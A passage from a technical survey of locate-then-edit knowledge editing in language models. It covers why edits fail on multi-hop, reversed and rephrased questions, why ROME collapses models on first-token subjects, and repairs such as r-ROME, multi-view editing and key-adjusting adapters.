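A question that describes the subject instead of naming it is a slightly different case, because the model may work out which subject is meant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give the example of an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain. The edited model outputs Hartford when asked for the capital of Spain, but Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso was a citizen.

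After edits with PMET, another locate-then-edit method, GPT-J answered questions that combine two facts. It got 64.29% right when the question named the edited subject, as in "the mayor of the capital city of Spain", and 2.93% right when the question only described the subject.

The cause seems to be timing. In the unedited model, information about the described subject peaked at the last token of the prompt in layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the subject's information at the last token in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the answer, so the model was using it. But locate-then-edit methods change earlier layers (3 to 8 for MEMIT in GPT-J), which have already run by the time the model works out that the country is Spain. *ACE* (2025) gives a similar account at the level of neurons, in which the unnamed subject activates the neurons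 needed for the next step.

Zhang and colleagues then added a second edit in deeper layers, using a prompt that described the subject. On questions where the edited fact came last, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. Some of the gain may come from overlap between the prompts and the test questions, because both were built from facts in the same dataset. The deeper edit helped much less with the ordinary prompt, which suggests that the key has to match both the layer and the way the question reaches the fact.

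### Is the causal mask to blame?

In the models discussed so far, the causal mask prevents a subject's tokens from attending to later words. Removing the mask might therefore allow edits to work in both directions. Masked diffusion language models provide a test because they learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, and each token can attend to the text on both sides.

Guo and colleagues studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They adapted causal tracing by replacing the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise. In LLaDA, the first layer's attention was the only single component with a large effect. Restoring it at the subject's tokens recovered about 24% of the lost probability.

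To find out what that attention was doing, they allowed the subject's tokens to read from only one kind of token at a time:

| Tokens the subject could read from | Share of the first layer's attention effect |
|---|---|
| Relation words only | 84% |
| Other subject tokens only | 21% |
| The same token only | 3% |
| The masked answer only | 0% |

The shares needn't add up to 100%, because each comes from a separate run. The relation enters the subject's vector at once, even when its words come after the subject. Restoring this attention together with the MLPs in the next eight layers recovered 94% of the lost probability.

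The key in these models therefore represents something like "Paris, asked about as a capital", whereas ROME's key in an ordinary model represents "Paris" and whatever came before it. When Guo and colleagues hid the subject and left the object visible, the object's tokens played the same role. So the model can start from England and look up its capital.

Bidirectional attention alone did not make ordinary subject-to-object edits work in LLaDA or Dream when the question named the object. After the edits, LLaDA's score on BAKE's open reverse questions went from 22.35% to 22.52%, and Dream's went from 20.26% to 20.13%. Across 1,000 LLaDA edits, the mean retrieved fraction was 0.61 for paraphrases but only 0.08 for open reverse questions.

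Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, so its result may still reflect training with a causal mask. But LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch without one, and it gave the same result.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared diffusion models with ordinary models of similar size and found that edits worked best in both when made in early to middle MLPs at the last subject token. The diffusion models have no causal mask, so the mask can't be the only reason that token is a good choice. Guo and colleagues found that other subject tokens also worked in LLaDA, but edits at the last one carried over best to paraphrases.

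There is an apparent conflict here with work on training, where masked diffusion models suffer much less from the reversal curse than ordinary models. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, offer an explanation that may resolve it. In their simplified one-layer model, a visible token $B$ at position $j$ supports the answer $A$ at position $i$ by

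$$\alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,B}.$$

Here $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored link from $B$ to $A$, which is the same regardless of the tokens' positions, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, which depends on those positions.

During training, the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" sometimes appears with "Paris" hidden. Filling the gap strengthens the link from France to Paris, and the model can reuse that link to complete "The capital of France is", although the order has changed. An ordinary edit never hides the subject, so it trains only the link from subject to object and adds no new reverse link. On this account, the reverse link depends on which word the model has to predict from which, and being able to read in both directions isn't enough. The theory covers a much simpler network than LLaDA, and part of it depends on statistical assumptions that may not hold in real models.

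### Writing both directions from one sentence

Guo and colleagues' own method, Multi-View Edit, adds the missing direction. From one sentence stating the new fact, it builds several partly masked versions, called views:

1. In the forward views, it hides the object and reads the key at the subject. Some views also hide 40% or 70% of the relation's words, and others add text before or after the sentence.
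2. In the reverse views, it hides the subject, shows the new object and reads the key there.
3. For each direction, it averages the keys and finds one value that gives the right answer across all the views.
4. It writes both pairs of keys and values into the early MLPs.

The partly hidden relations are there because the key depends on how the relation is worded. An edit fitted to a single wording may match other wordings poorly. The scores on open reverse questions separate the effect of the new direction from the effect of these extra views:

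| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Subject to object only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, relation words intact | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, relation words partly hidden | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The last row is the full multi-view method. A version with the same number of views as the simpler two-way edit (14 per direction) scored 63.8% on LLaDA, so the method's advantage doesn't come from having more views.

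It is less clear how the extra views help. Adding a reverse key raised LLaDA's retrieved fraction on reverse questions from 0.08 to 0.56. The full set of views raised it only to 0.61, but accuracy rose by 21 points. On paraphrases, where retrieval also barely changed, Guo and colleagues credit a better value, which pushes the model harder towards the right answer once retrieved. A better value may also explain the gain on reverse questions.

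These scores measure how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so they don't mean that it would write the right answer 63% or 84% of the time. On another benchmark, where the models generated free text, they still answered most paraphrased questions incorrectly after multi-view editing. The method also requires identifying which words are the subject, the relation and the object.

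Guo and colleagues argue that a causal mask prevents a model from expressing a reverse association natively. This is true of a single sentence in a fixed order, but an editor can reword the sentence. "The capital of England is" puts England before the answer, so ROME could store "Paris" at the key for England as an ordinary edit. Most published results for left-to-right models come from editors that wrote only the original direction, so they don't measure how well a pair of edits would work. BIRD is an exception because it adds a two-way training objective, but it reached only 2.9% on GPT-J and 0.28% on Llama-2 7B.

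### Does the structure of stored relations matter more?

A competing explanation is that one-way edits result from how the model represents relations. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small left-to-right models in which an edit to one fact spread to the reverse fact. These models had a causal mask, so the mask doesn't make one-way edits inevitable.

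The training data described 1,000 invented families of ten people each, using eight relations such as husband, wife, father and daughter. For half of the families, the researchers left out every father and mother fact. A model could infer these from the other facts. For example, if B is A's husband and C is B's son, then B is C's father. The researchers trained 27 models with different random seeds and amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

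All the models learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1.0, they all did badly on the missing facts. At 1.0 or above, some still failed, while others answered almost every question correctly.

Kim and colleagues then looked for a bilinear structure, in which a matrix $M_r$ for each relation scores how well a subject's vector $s$ and an object's vector $o$ fit together:

$$s^{\top}M_r\,o = o^{\top}M_r^{\top}s.$$

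The right-hand side is the same score with the two people swapped. If the model stores "husband" in this form, the transposed matrix $M_r^{\top}$ represents "wife", so the model doesn't need to store the reverse fact separately. In a model without the reversal curse, matrices fitted in this way picked out the right person more than 95% of the time at their best layers, where chance was one in three. Their transposes also worked for the inverse relations. A model with the reversal curse showed little of this structure.

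The researchers fine-tuned one MLP layer to give a woman a new husband, then asked about the facts that should follow. The new husband should have her as his wife, and her children should have him as their father. The direct edit almost always succeeded in models with and without the reversal curse, but it spread to the other facts only in models without it. The fit of the bilinear matrices to a model closely predicted how far its edits spread ($R^2 = 0.939$).

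The test was easier than BAKE in one respect, because the reverse question repeated part of the edited subject's name, which could help the model retrieve the edit. Everyone in a family has the same middle and last names, and the new husband came from the same family. The repeated names can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models that failed were given the same names.

Weight decay and the random seed may also have produced both the bilinear structure and the spread of edits, so the correlation doesn't show that the structure causes edits to spread. Edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, while the structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to come before the structure has fully formed, so that later layers can build on the change.

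The two accounts are compatible. An edit can affect only the computations that use what it changed, and more computations might do so in a model with the right structure. Nobody knows how common that structure is in large pretrained models, and Kim and colleagues expect it to vary between kinds of knowledge. BAKE's near-zero scores suggest that current edits gain little from the structure, if it exists in these models. One way to find out would be to fit the same matrices for each relation in a model such as Llama-3 8B and check whether edits work in reverse more often for the relations that fit well.

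## What changes when the subject is the first word of the prompt?

With the original ROME code, a single edit could wreck a model if the edit's subject was one token long and came first in the prompt. Changing the creator of Minecraft to IBM wrecked GPT-2 XL, and making Canada a member of FIFA instead of NATO wrecked GPT-J. This was partly due to a mistake in the code and partly to the unusual way a model represents whichever token comes first.

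*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) called these "disabling edits". They changed the weights about a thousand times as much as other ROME edits, even when they were the first edit to a fresh model. The model still learned the new fact, so such an edit would pass a test of efficacy alone.

### Detecting a collapse

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched for these cases by applying each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and measuring its perplexity, which is a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $T$ tokens,

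$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

A model with a perplexity of 50 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2 7B, fewer than 0.4% of the edits in each model.

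The damage extended to unrelated tasks. The worst-affected copy of GPT-J scored 51.9% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, compared with 75.4% before the edit. Its score on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 61.4% to zero. Such damage does not always show up in specificity scores. After an edit that reassigned the Apple product Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect score on unrelated facts but a perplexity of 6,275.

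Nearly all the GPT-2 XL and GPT-J cases had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. In the Llama-2 cases, the subject usually ended in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr."

### Two keys where there should be one

ROME's published formula uses one key throughout, the average $k_*$ over texts with random prefixes. The code used $k_*$ in some places and the key of the bare, unprefixed prompt, $k_u$, in others. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, discovered this independently. The code's weight change was

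$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_u}.$$

For most subjects the two keys are similar and the mix-up does little harm. In the collapse cases they differ so much that the denominator nearly vanishes, which makes the weight change enormous. Yang and colleagues report these averages for the denominator, and these perplexities before and after editing:

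| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, collapse cases | Perplexity before | Perplexity after, collapse cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.77 | 26,084.66 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.04 | 25,909.24 |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.18 | 10,574.76 |

The numerator was only about twice its normal size in GPT-2 XL, so the denominator accounts for nearly all of the difference. The paper presents the last column as maximum perplexities, but its appendix reports an average of 19,877.79 and a maximum of 179,185.99 for GPT-2 XL's collapse cases, so the true maximum is probably much higher than 26,084.66. At either perplexity, the model can no longer write coherent text.

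The retrieved fraction helps to explain why an edit about one subject ruins everything else. With the mixed keys, a prompt whose key is $k$ retrieves

$$f_{\text{code}}(k) = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}{k_u^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The fraction equals 1 when $k = k_u$, so the edit works as intended on the bare prompt. But the same subject may appear later in a text and produce a key close to $k_*$. If the numerator is then about as large as the denominator of a normal edit, the fraction is roughly $9.60/0.04 = 240$. An unrelated key with a hundredth of that similarity would retrieve more than twice the edit's full effect.

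### The repair and what it revealed

Yang and colleagues repaired the code by using $k_*$ everywhere, and called the result C-ROME (Consistent-ROME). On the collapse cases, the highest perplexity was then 70.71 for GPT-2 XL and 51.77 for GPT-J, close to the perplexity of the unedited models. Gupta and colleagues made the same repair under the name r-ROME. After 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, efficacy was 97.9% with r-ROME and 62.4% with the original code.

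The model no longer collapsed, but in the cases that had caused collapse, it mostly failed to learn the new fact. C-ROME's efficacy on these cases was 5.19% for GPT-2 XL (4 of 77 edits) and 30.59% for GPT-J (26 of 85), whereas it usually exceeds 90%. The edit is now stored at $k_*$, but the test prompt starts with the subject and so produces $k_u$. Inverting the earlier rough calculation gives $0.04/9.60$, so that prompt retrieves about 0.4% of the edit.

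When Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts, efficacy rose to 100% on both models. The text came from the prefixes used to compute the key, so this was an easy test, and it doesn't show that the edits would work after any text at all. Paraphrase success also stayed low, at 16.88% for GPT-2 XL's collapse cases against 41.88% for its other edits. (Even the second figure is far below the 95.75% that Gupta and colleagues report for r-ROME on the same model, probably because they require only that the new object beat the old one.)

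### Length and position

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried the original method on three new edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Subject | Tokens | Place in prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | More than one | Start | Normal |
| Germany | One | Middle | Normal |
| China | One | Start | Perplexity about 50 times higher |

For "China", the denominator and the size of the weight change each differed from its normal range by a factor of about a thousand. Both returned to normal with r-ROME.

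One would expect this pattern if the first token causes the problem. ROME reads its key at the last token of the subject, which for "Sri Lanka" comes after "Sri" and can attend to it. Three hand-picked edits with different relations are weak evidence by themselves, but Yang and colleagues had already made a more direct comparison by putting random text before the prompts that caused collapse. The subjects' keys then moved back among the normal ones.

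### Why the first token is unusual

Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. Yang and colleagues looked for the same oddity in the encoder of T5-3B, where attention runs in both directions, and found no clear difference between first tokens and later ones. T5 also differs from the GPT models in other ways, so this result is evidence that the mask is a cause, but not proof.

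Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the steps in Llama and Qwen models. A token that attends only to itself gives itself an attention weight of 1, whatever the prompt. Attention then reduces to a fixed linear map,

$$\text{attention}(h_1) = W_{VO}^{\top}\,h_1,$$

where $h_1$ is the first token's vector and $W_{VO}$ combines the value and output matrices of all the heads. This map turns the vector towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies enormously in a few coordinates. Researchers call the resulting outliers massive activations. In the seven models tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced them in first position, and the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere.

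*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports activations of about 2,000 in Llama-2 7B, where the median was about 0.2. These matter for editing because the model normalizes each token's vector to a standard length before every attention or MLP block. If a few coordinates make up nearly all of the length, this shrinks the others to almost nothing, including most of what distinguishes "China" from "Minecraft". The MLP then receives nearly the same input for both words and produces nearly the same key.

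Yang and colleagues found that the keys of first tokens in GPT-2 XL were close together at the layer that ROME edits. They lay an average of 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. The gap opened much earlier, after layer 8. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, saw a similarly sudden change in Qwen3-4B, where one early layer creates the massive activation and the first token's vector then stays almost the same across different inputs.

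Gupta and colleagues also tested another possible repair, p-ROME, which uses the unprefixed key everywhere so that a prompt starting with the subject would match its own edit. But if all first tokens have similar keys, an edit stored at one might also take effect when a different word comes first. Their specificity scores for p-ROME were good on average, but they didn't report these cases separately.

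### Attention sinks and position embeddings

Later tokens often direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, which makes it an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) suggests that this keeps the vectors of the other tokens from blending together. The start token passes on very little information, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the other tokens.

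In GPT-2, the attention sink depends heavily on the learned position vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studied the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. Tokens in the second half of the text gave the first position 56.3% of their attention on average. Replacing the first position vector with the second cut this to 1.7%, while erasing the first word's embedding left it at 56.1%. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found a similar dependence in GPT-2 XL, where swapping the position vectors of the first token and another token moved the sink to the other token.

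Yang and colleagues tested whether position also explains the collapses. They gave first-token subjects the position embedding of the second token, and did the reverse for normal edits whose subject was the second token. These are the average perplexities after a ROME edit:

| Model | First-token subject | Same, with second position | Second-token subject | Same, with first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
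| GPT-2 XL | 19,878 | 1,398 | 69 | 39,715 |
| GPT-J | 28,835 | 26,978 | 49 | 49 |
| Llama-2 7B, no start token | 67,437 | 72,693 | 33 | 2,105 |

In GPT-2 XL the position vector clearly matters, but every collapse case stayed above 1,000 even after the second token's position vector replaced the first's. The same swap had no effect on first-token subjects in GPT-J or Llama-2. Both models use rotary encoding, which depends on the distance between two tokens. The first token attends only to itself, so that distance is always zero and the swap could hardly have changed the token's vector. The result in these two models therefore doesn't rule out an effect of being first.

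Rotary encoding may also explain a few exceptions among GPT-J's collapse cases, where the subject was longer than one token, such as "Jackson Jackson". According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), rotary models have trouble telling a repeated token from the first token. If all the tokens so far are the same, averaging over them gives the same result as attending to one. This explanation fits "Jackson Jackson" only approximately, because GPT-J's tokenizer treats "Jackson" after a space as a different token. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation on edits.

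The wider link between massive activations and collapse is also untested, and results on Mistral-7B seem to conflict with it. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found no massive activation at Mistral's first word when they left out the start-of-text token, yet Yang and colleagues made the model collapse under that condition. However, Oh and colleagues illustrate their finding with a single short text, and the 2024 work on massive activations lists Mistral among the models that do have them at the first token. A better test would use models like those that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with an extra normalization step, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left attention sinks about as common as before. If the original ROME code did not make such a model collapse, massive activations would be the likely cause of the collapse in other models.

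### Start-of-text tokens

Llama-2 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B survived the edits that made the GPT models collapse. Their tokenizers add a special token at the start of every input, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed this token, all three models collapsed after the same edits.

The protection therefore depends on whether the experimenter adds a start token to the input, so two tests of the same edit can give different results if only one adds it. Some newer models, such as Qwen3-4B, don't add one at all. Shi and colleagues consistently found Qwen3-4B's massive activations on the first ordinary token of the text.

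### Llama-2's full stops

Llama-2 collapsed in 21 cases with the start token in place, and these cases remain unexplained. Their subjects all end in a full stop, and the same edits did not damage GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7B or Llama-3 8B. Yang and colleagues chose not to investigate the problem because it was so rare.

Research on massive activations suggests a possible cause. Llama-2 7B has these activations at the first full stop in a text as well as at the first token. In Oh and colleagues' example, Llama-2 7B kept the massive activation at the full stop when a start token was present, Mistral lost it, and Llama-3 8B had none there with or without the start token. This pattern is consistent with which of the three models collapsed.

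It could also explain why the two keys differ. The full stop in "Jr." is the first one in the bare prompt. Gupta and colleagues' example random prefixes all end in a full stop, so after any of them the full stop in "Jr." is no longer the first and should have an ordinary key. If this is right, computing the averaged key from prefixes without full stops or line breaks should prevent these collapses, even with the original code.

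## Why can a small change in the subject's wording defeat an edit?

A locate-then-edit method stores an edit under the key for one form of the subject's name, and another name for the same subject can produce a very different key. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica works for "Slovenia" but can fail for "Republic of Slovenia". The method takes the key at the name's last token, which is the same in both cases, so the difference between the keys must come from the words before it.

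### Rephrased names, shuffled names and long contexts

To measure how often this happens, Yan and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B one fact at a time, using 400 test facts from CounterFact that the model already knew. An edit succeeded only if the new object became the model's top answer, a stricter rule than CounterFact's own. They then changed the prompts in three ways:

- **Rephrased subject:** GPT-4o mini wrote ten other names for each subject.
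- **Shuffled subject:** they put the tokens of the name in a random order, so that "Sloven" + "ia" became "ia" + "Sloven".
- **Long context:** they added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text.

| Method | Original prompt | Rephrased subject | Shuffled subject | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0% | 61.0% | 13.0% | 89.8% |
| R-ROME | 99.7% | 58.9% | 14.7% | 89.5% |
| EMMET | 99.7% | 59.7% | 16.3% | 83.7% |
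| MEMIT | 99.3% | 73.3% | 30.0% | 92.3% |

R-ROME fixes a mistake in ROME's original code, so that mistake doesn't explain the failures. EMMET extends ROME to batches of edits. ROME's results followed the same pattern on Mistral-7B, with 71.1% success on rephrased subjects and 14.6% on shuffled ones, and on Qwen2-7B, with 63.2% and 20.0%.

The shuffled prompts are useful for studying word order, but it isn't fair to expect an edit to work on them. "ia Sloven" isn't a name for Slovenia, so a model that doesn't answer "Antarctica" has made no mistake. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling destroys the meaning, and use the shuffled prompts to see how the key shifts when the same tokens appear in different positions. Shuffling often also changes which token comes last, so the 13% reflects both the new order and a new token at the place where the key forms. Shuffling only the earlier tokens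 of longer names would separate the two effects.

It is fairer to expect an edit to hold when the subject is rephrased. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) requires an edit to the siblings of the musician Prince to apply to "Prince Roger Nelson" as well. The benchmark *UniEdit* (2025) includes the same kind of test. But a language model wrote the alternative names for the Llama-2 experiment, and some may have been vague or slightly wrong, so ROME's 39% failure rate may be slightly too high.

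Yan and colleagues found large changes in the keys, measured by whitened similarity at layer 5 on the scale that matches the retrieved fraction. Rephrasing and shuffling generally reduced the similarity to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. After long unrelated text, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

Since 61% of rephrased prompts still worked, many edits must be strong enough to succeed when a prompt retrieves no more than 40% of the edit. That fits the study's finding that ROME writes much longer value vectors than the ones it replaces. However, the similarities don't explain why rephrased names did so much better than shuffled ones, because both usually fell below 0.4. Later layers may handle a scrambled name differently.

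Reading the key at a different token would probably not help. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Is Editable*, moved ROME's edit from the last subject token to the last token of the question. Accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on paraphrased ones. The key at the last token can depend on the whole question, so it presumably varies more with the wording.

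### Why not make the edit stronger?

A stronger edit also has more effect on other subjects. Yan and colleagues express this trade-off as two conditions on the whitened similarity $\beta(k) = k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$. Every key for the edited fact must be close enough to the stored key, and every key for another fact must be far enough away:

$$\beta(k_{\text{same}}) \ge \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\lVert (w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})^{\top} W_V \rVert\,\lVert v_* \rVert}, \qquad |\beta(k_{\text{other}})| \le \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w \lVert w - w_{\text{new}} \rVert\,\lVert W_V \rVert\,\lVert v_* \rVert}.$$

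Here $\epsilon_1$ is the old object's lead before the edit, in logits, and $\epsilon_2$ is the lead the new object should have afterwards. $\epsilon_3$ is the right answer's lead over the new object on a prompt about something else. Each $w$ is a word's output vector, and $W_V$ is the attention matrix that carries the edited value towards the output.

Both limits are inversely proportional to the length of the value, $\lVert v_* \rVert$. Doubling this length halves the similarity that a rephrased name needs, but also halves the similarity that an unrelated subject can safely have. The ratio between the limits stays the same, so changing the length alone can't satisfy both conditions if some unrelated keys are closer to the edited key than some keys for the right subject are.

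Suppose the old object leads the new one by 5 logits and a rephrased name retrieves 40% of the edit. To change the answer for the rephrased name, the full edit must produce a shift of more than 12.5 logits. If another subject retrieves 30% of the same edit, its answer shifts by more than 3.75 logits, enough to overturn a correct answer that leads by 3. A full shift of 8 logits would preserve that subject's answer, which would shift by only 2.4 logits, but the edit would fail on the rephrased name, where the shift would be only 3.2.

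*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the same fact into several layers of GPT-J improved accuracy on reworded questions but made the edit less specific. In one test, accuracy on reworded questions rose from 79.7% with an edit in layer 5 to 91.6% with copies in six layers. On CounterFact, specificity fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. Editing a single deeper layer did not solve the problem, because the keys for the original and reworded prompts became less similar with depth. An edit in layer 20 gave only 28.1% accuracy on the same reworded questions.

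It is less certain how often unrelated keys come too close. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys resembling those of CounterFact subjects. The nearest match for "Michael Jordan" was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", and the nearest for "BMW Z3" ended in "The Toyota Celica". But these were only the closest matches in all that text. Their scores (3,898.8 for "Kobe") also aren't on the same scale as the similarities for rephrased names, so comparing them can't show whether "Kobe" retrieves more of a Jordan edit than another name for Jordan would.

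The condition on unrelated keys is also stricter than necessary because it assumes that the edit pushes directly towards a wrong answer. A key can therefore exceed the limit without causing an error. ROME left 96.1% of the related facts in the Llama-2 test intact.

### Several edits to one subject

Someone who updates a person's employer may also need to update their job title and home city. CounterFact averages 1.1 facts per subject, so it rarely tests such repeated edits. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built S2RKE, a benchmark with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts for each. They found that later ROME and MEMIT edits to a subject interfered with earlier ones. In GPT-J, the keys for two facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1.

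Because of the causal mask, "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is" have the same key at "Smith", so editing both facts with MEMIT requires that key to map to two different values. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) reports that MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply when a batch contained two edits to the same subject and fell below 50% with ten. Edits to different subjects showed almost no decline. *EAMET* (2025) reports that most editing methods perform worse as the number of edited facts per subject grows.

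MEMIT-Merge gives all the facts about a subject one shared value, which it optimises to produce the right object for each relation:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j).$$

With 100 edits to one subject in Llama-3 8B, this raised efficacy from 38% to 71%.

The shared value creates a new problem. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that models edited this way recalled the new facts when completing statements but often failed to when answering questions or following instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, efficacy was 99.2% for statements and 75.5% for instructions.

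They investigated using two measurements. The **tolerance radius** is the amount of random noise that the edited value can absorb while the model still gives the new object at least 90% of the time. The **output shift** is how far the edited layer's contribution moves when the prompt changes from a statement to a question or an instruction:

$$D = \lVert \Delta W\,(k_{\text{new prompt}} - k_{\text{statement}}) \rVert,$$

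where $\Delta W$ is the weight change.

For single edits, the average tolerance radius was 92.9, so changing the prompt did little harm. For several edits to one subject, the average radius was 23.3, less than the average shift of 26.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller radius to the relations pulling the shared value in nearly perpendicular directions during optimisation. Few values satisfy all the relations, so a small disturbance can break at least one.

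The keys appeared stable when the subject's name stayed the same, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 across statements, questions and instructions. The similarities in the Llama-2 experiment were much lower, partly because that experiment changed the subject's name and partly because the two studies measured similarity differently.

### How nearly identical keys can retrieve half an edit

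Cosine similarity counts every direction equally, while whitened similarity gives more weight to rare ones. Suppose that keys vary much more along the first coordinate than the second:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = (1,\ 0.1), \qquad k = (1,\ 0).$$

The query $k$ differs from the stored key only in its small second coordinate, and their cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{1.01} = 0.995$. But $C^{-1}k_* = (1, 10)$, so the retrieved fraction is

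$$f(k) = \frac{1 \times 1 + 0 \times 10}{1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Half of the edit is missing even though the two keys point in almost exactly the same direction. A similarity of 0.9 between a statement and a question can therefore still come with a large loss.

Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix would almost remove this loss, but it would also affect subjects that should not change. Let $(1, -0.1)$ be the key of a different subject:

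| Query | Cosine similarity to $k_*$ | Retrieved fraction with $C$ | Retrieved fraction with the identity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored key, $(1, 0.1)$ | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same subject, new wording, $(1, 0)$ | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Different subject, $(1, -0.1)$ | 0.980 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

No other matrix would solve the problem in this example. The retrieved fraction is linear in the query key, and the reworded key lies exactly halfway between the other two, so it must retrieve the average of what they retrieve. If the edit has no effect on the other subject, the new wording can retrieve only half of the edit. Real keys have thousands of coordinates and rarely line up like this, but when they do, an editor has to change the keys themselves.

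The formula also helps to interpret the output shift. When several edits share one key and one value, the shift is, up to a constant factor,

$$\bigl(f(k) - 1\bigr)\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

This is the missing part of the edit, and it points back towards the old output. Random noise of the same length mostly points in directions unrelated to the answer, so it may well do less damage. The tolerance radius is therefore only a rough guide to how much shift an edit can survive. The averages also hide variation between edits. About three-quarters of the instructed prompts succeeded even though the average shift was larger than the average radius.

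### Moving the keys with a trained adapter

Yan and colleagues developed a method called REP (Robust Edit Pathway), which moves the keys with a small trained network, or adapter. One part of the adapter calculates a correction to the key, and a gate decides whether to apply it:

$$\hat{k} = k + \text{gate}(k)\,\text{proj}(k).$$

Training moves the keys for other names of the subject towards the stored key and penalises any movement of the stored key. The training objective rescales the adjusted keys to a standard length, because the adapter otherwise learned to raise their similarity by making them longer. At test time, keys below the gate's threshold stay unchanged. Because of the gate, the adapter isn't limited to a linear rule like the one in the example. It could move $(1, 0)$ towards the stored key and leave $(1, -0.1)$ unchanged if it can distinguish them.

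For each fact, the adapter trained on half of the altered prompts, without seeing the new object. The other half tested whether the correction carried over to changes it had not seen. These are the results for ROME on Llama-2:

| Change to the prompt | Seen in training: ROME | Seen in training: with REP | Unseen: ROME | Unseen: with REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased subject | 61.0% | 88.0% | 62.6% | 75.5% |
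| Shuffled subject | 13.0% | 59.9% | 13.7% | 28.7% |
| Long context | 89.8% | 91.7% | 89.8% | 91.3% |

The gain on rephrased names fell from 27 points to 13 when the names were new to the adapter. That is still useful, but edits continued to fail on about a quarter of the new names. It is harder to judge how useful the gains on shuffled names are, because edits don't need to work on shuffled names.

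REP's side effects depended on the model. With ROME on Llama-2, adding REP reduced the share of related facts left intact only from 96.1% to 94.6%. On Qwen2-7B, the share fell from 90.3% to 81.8% with MEMIT and from 92.5% to 76.4% with EMMET. EMMET also had one of the largest gains on Qwen2, from 30.0% to 87.1% on unseen shuffled names, so the adapter may simply have been applying the edit too broadly. The experiments covered only one edit at a time, and each adapter needs its own training.

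### Training on varied prompts and dropping the covariance

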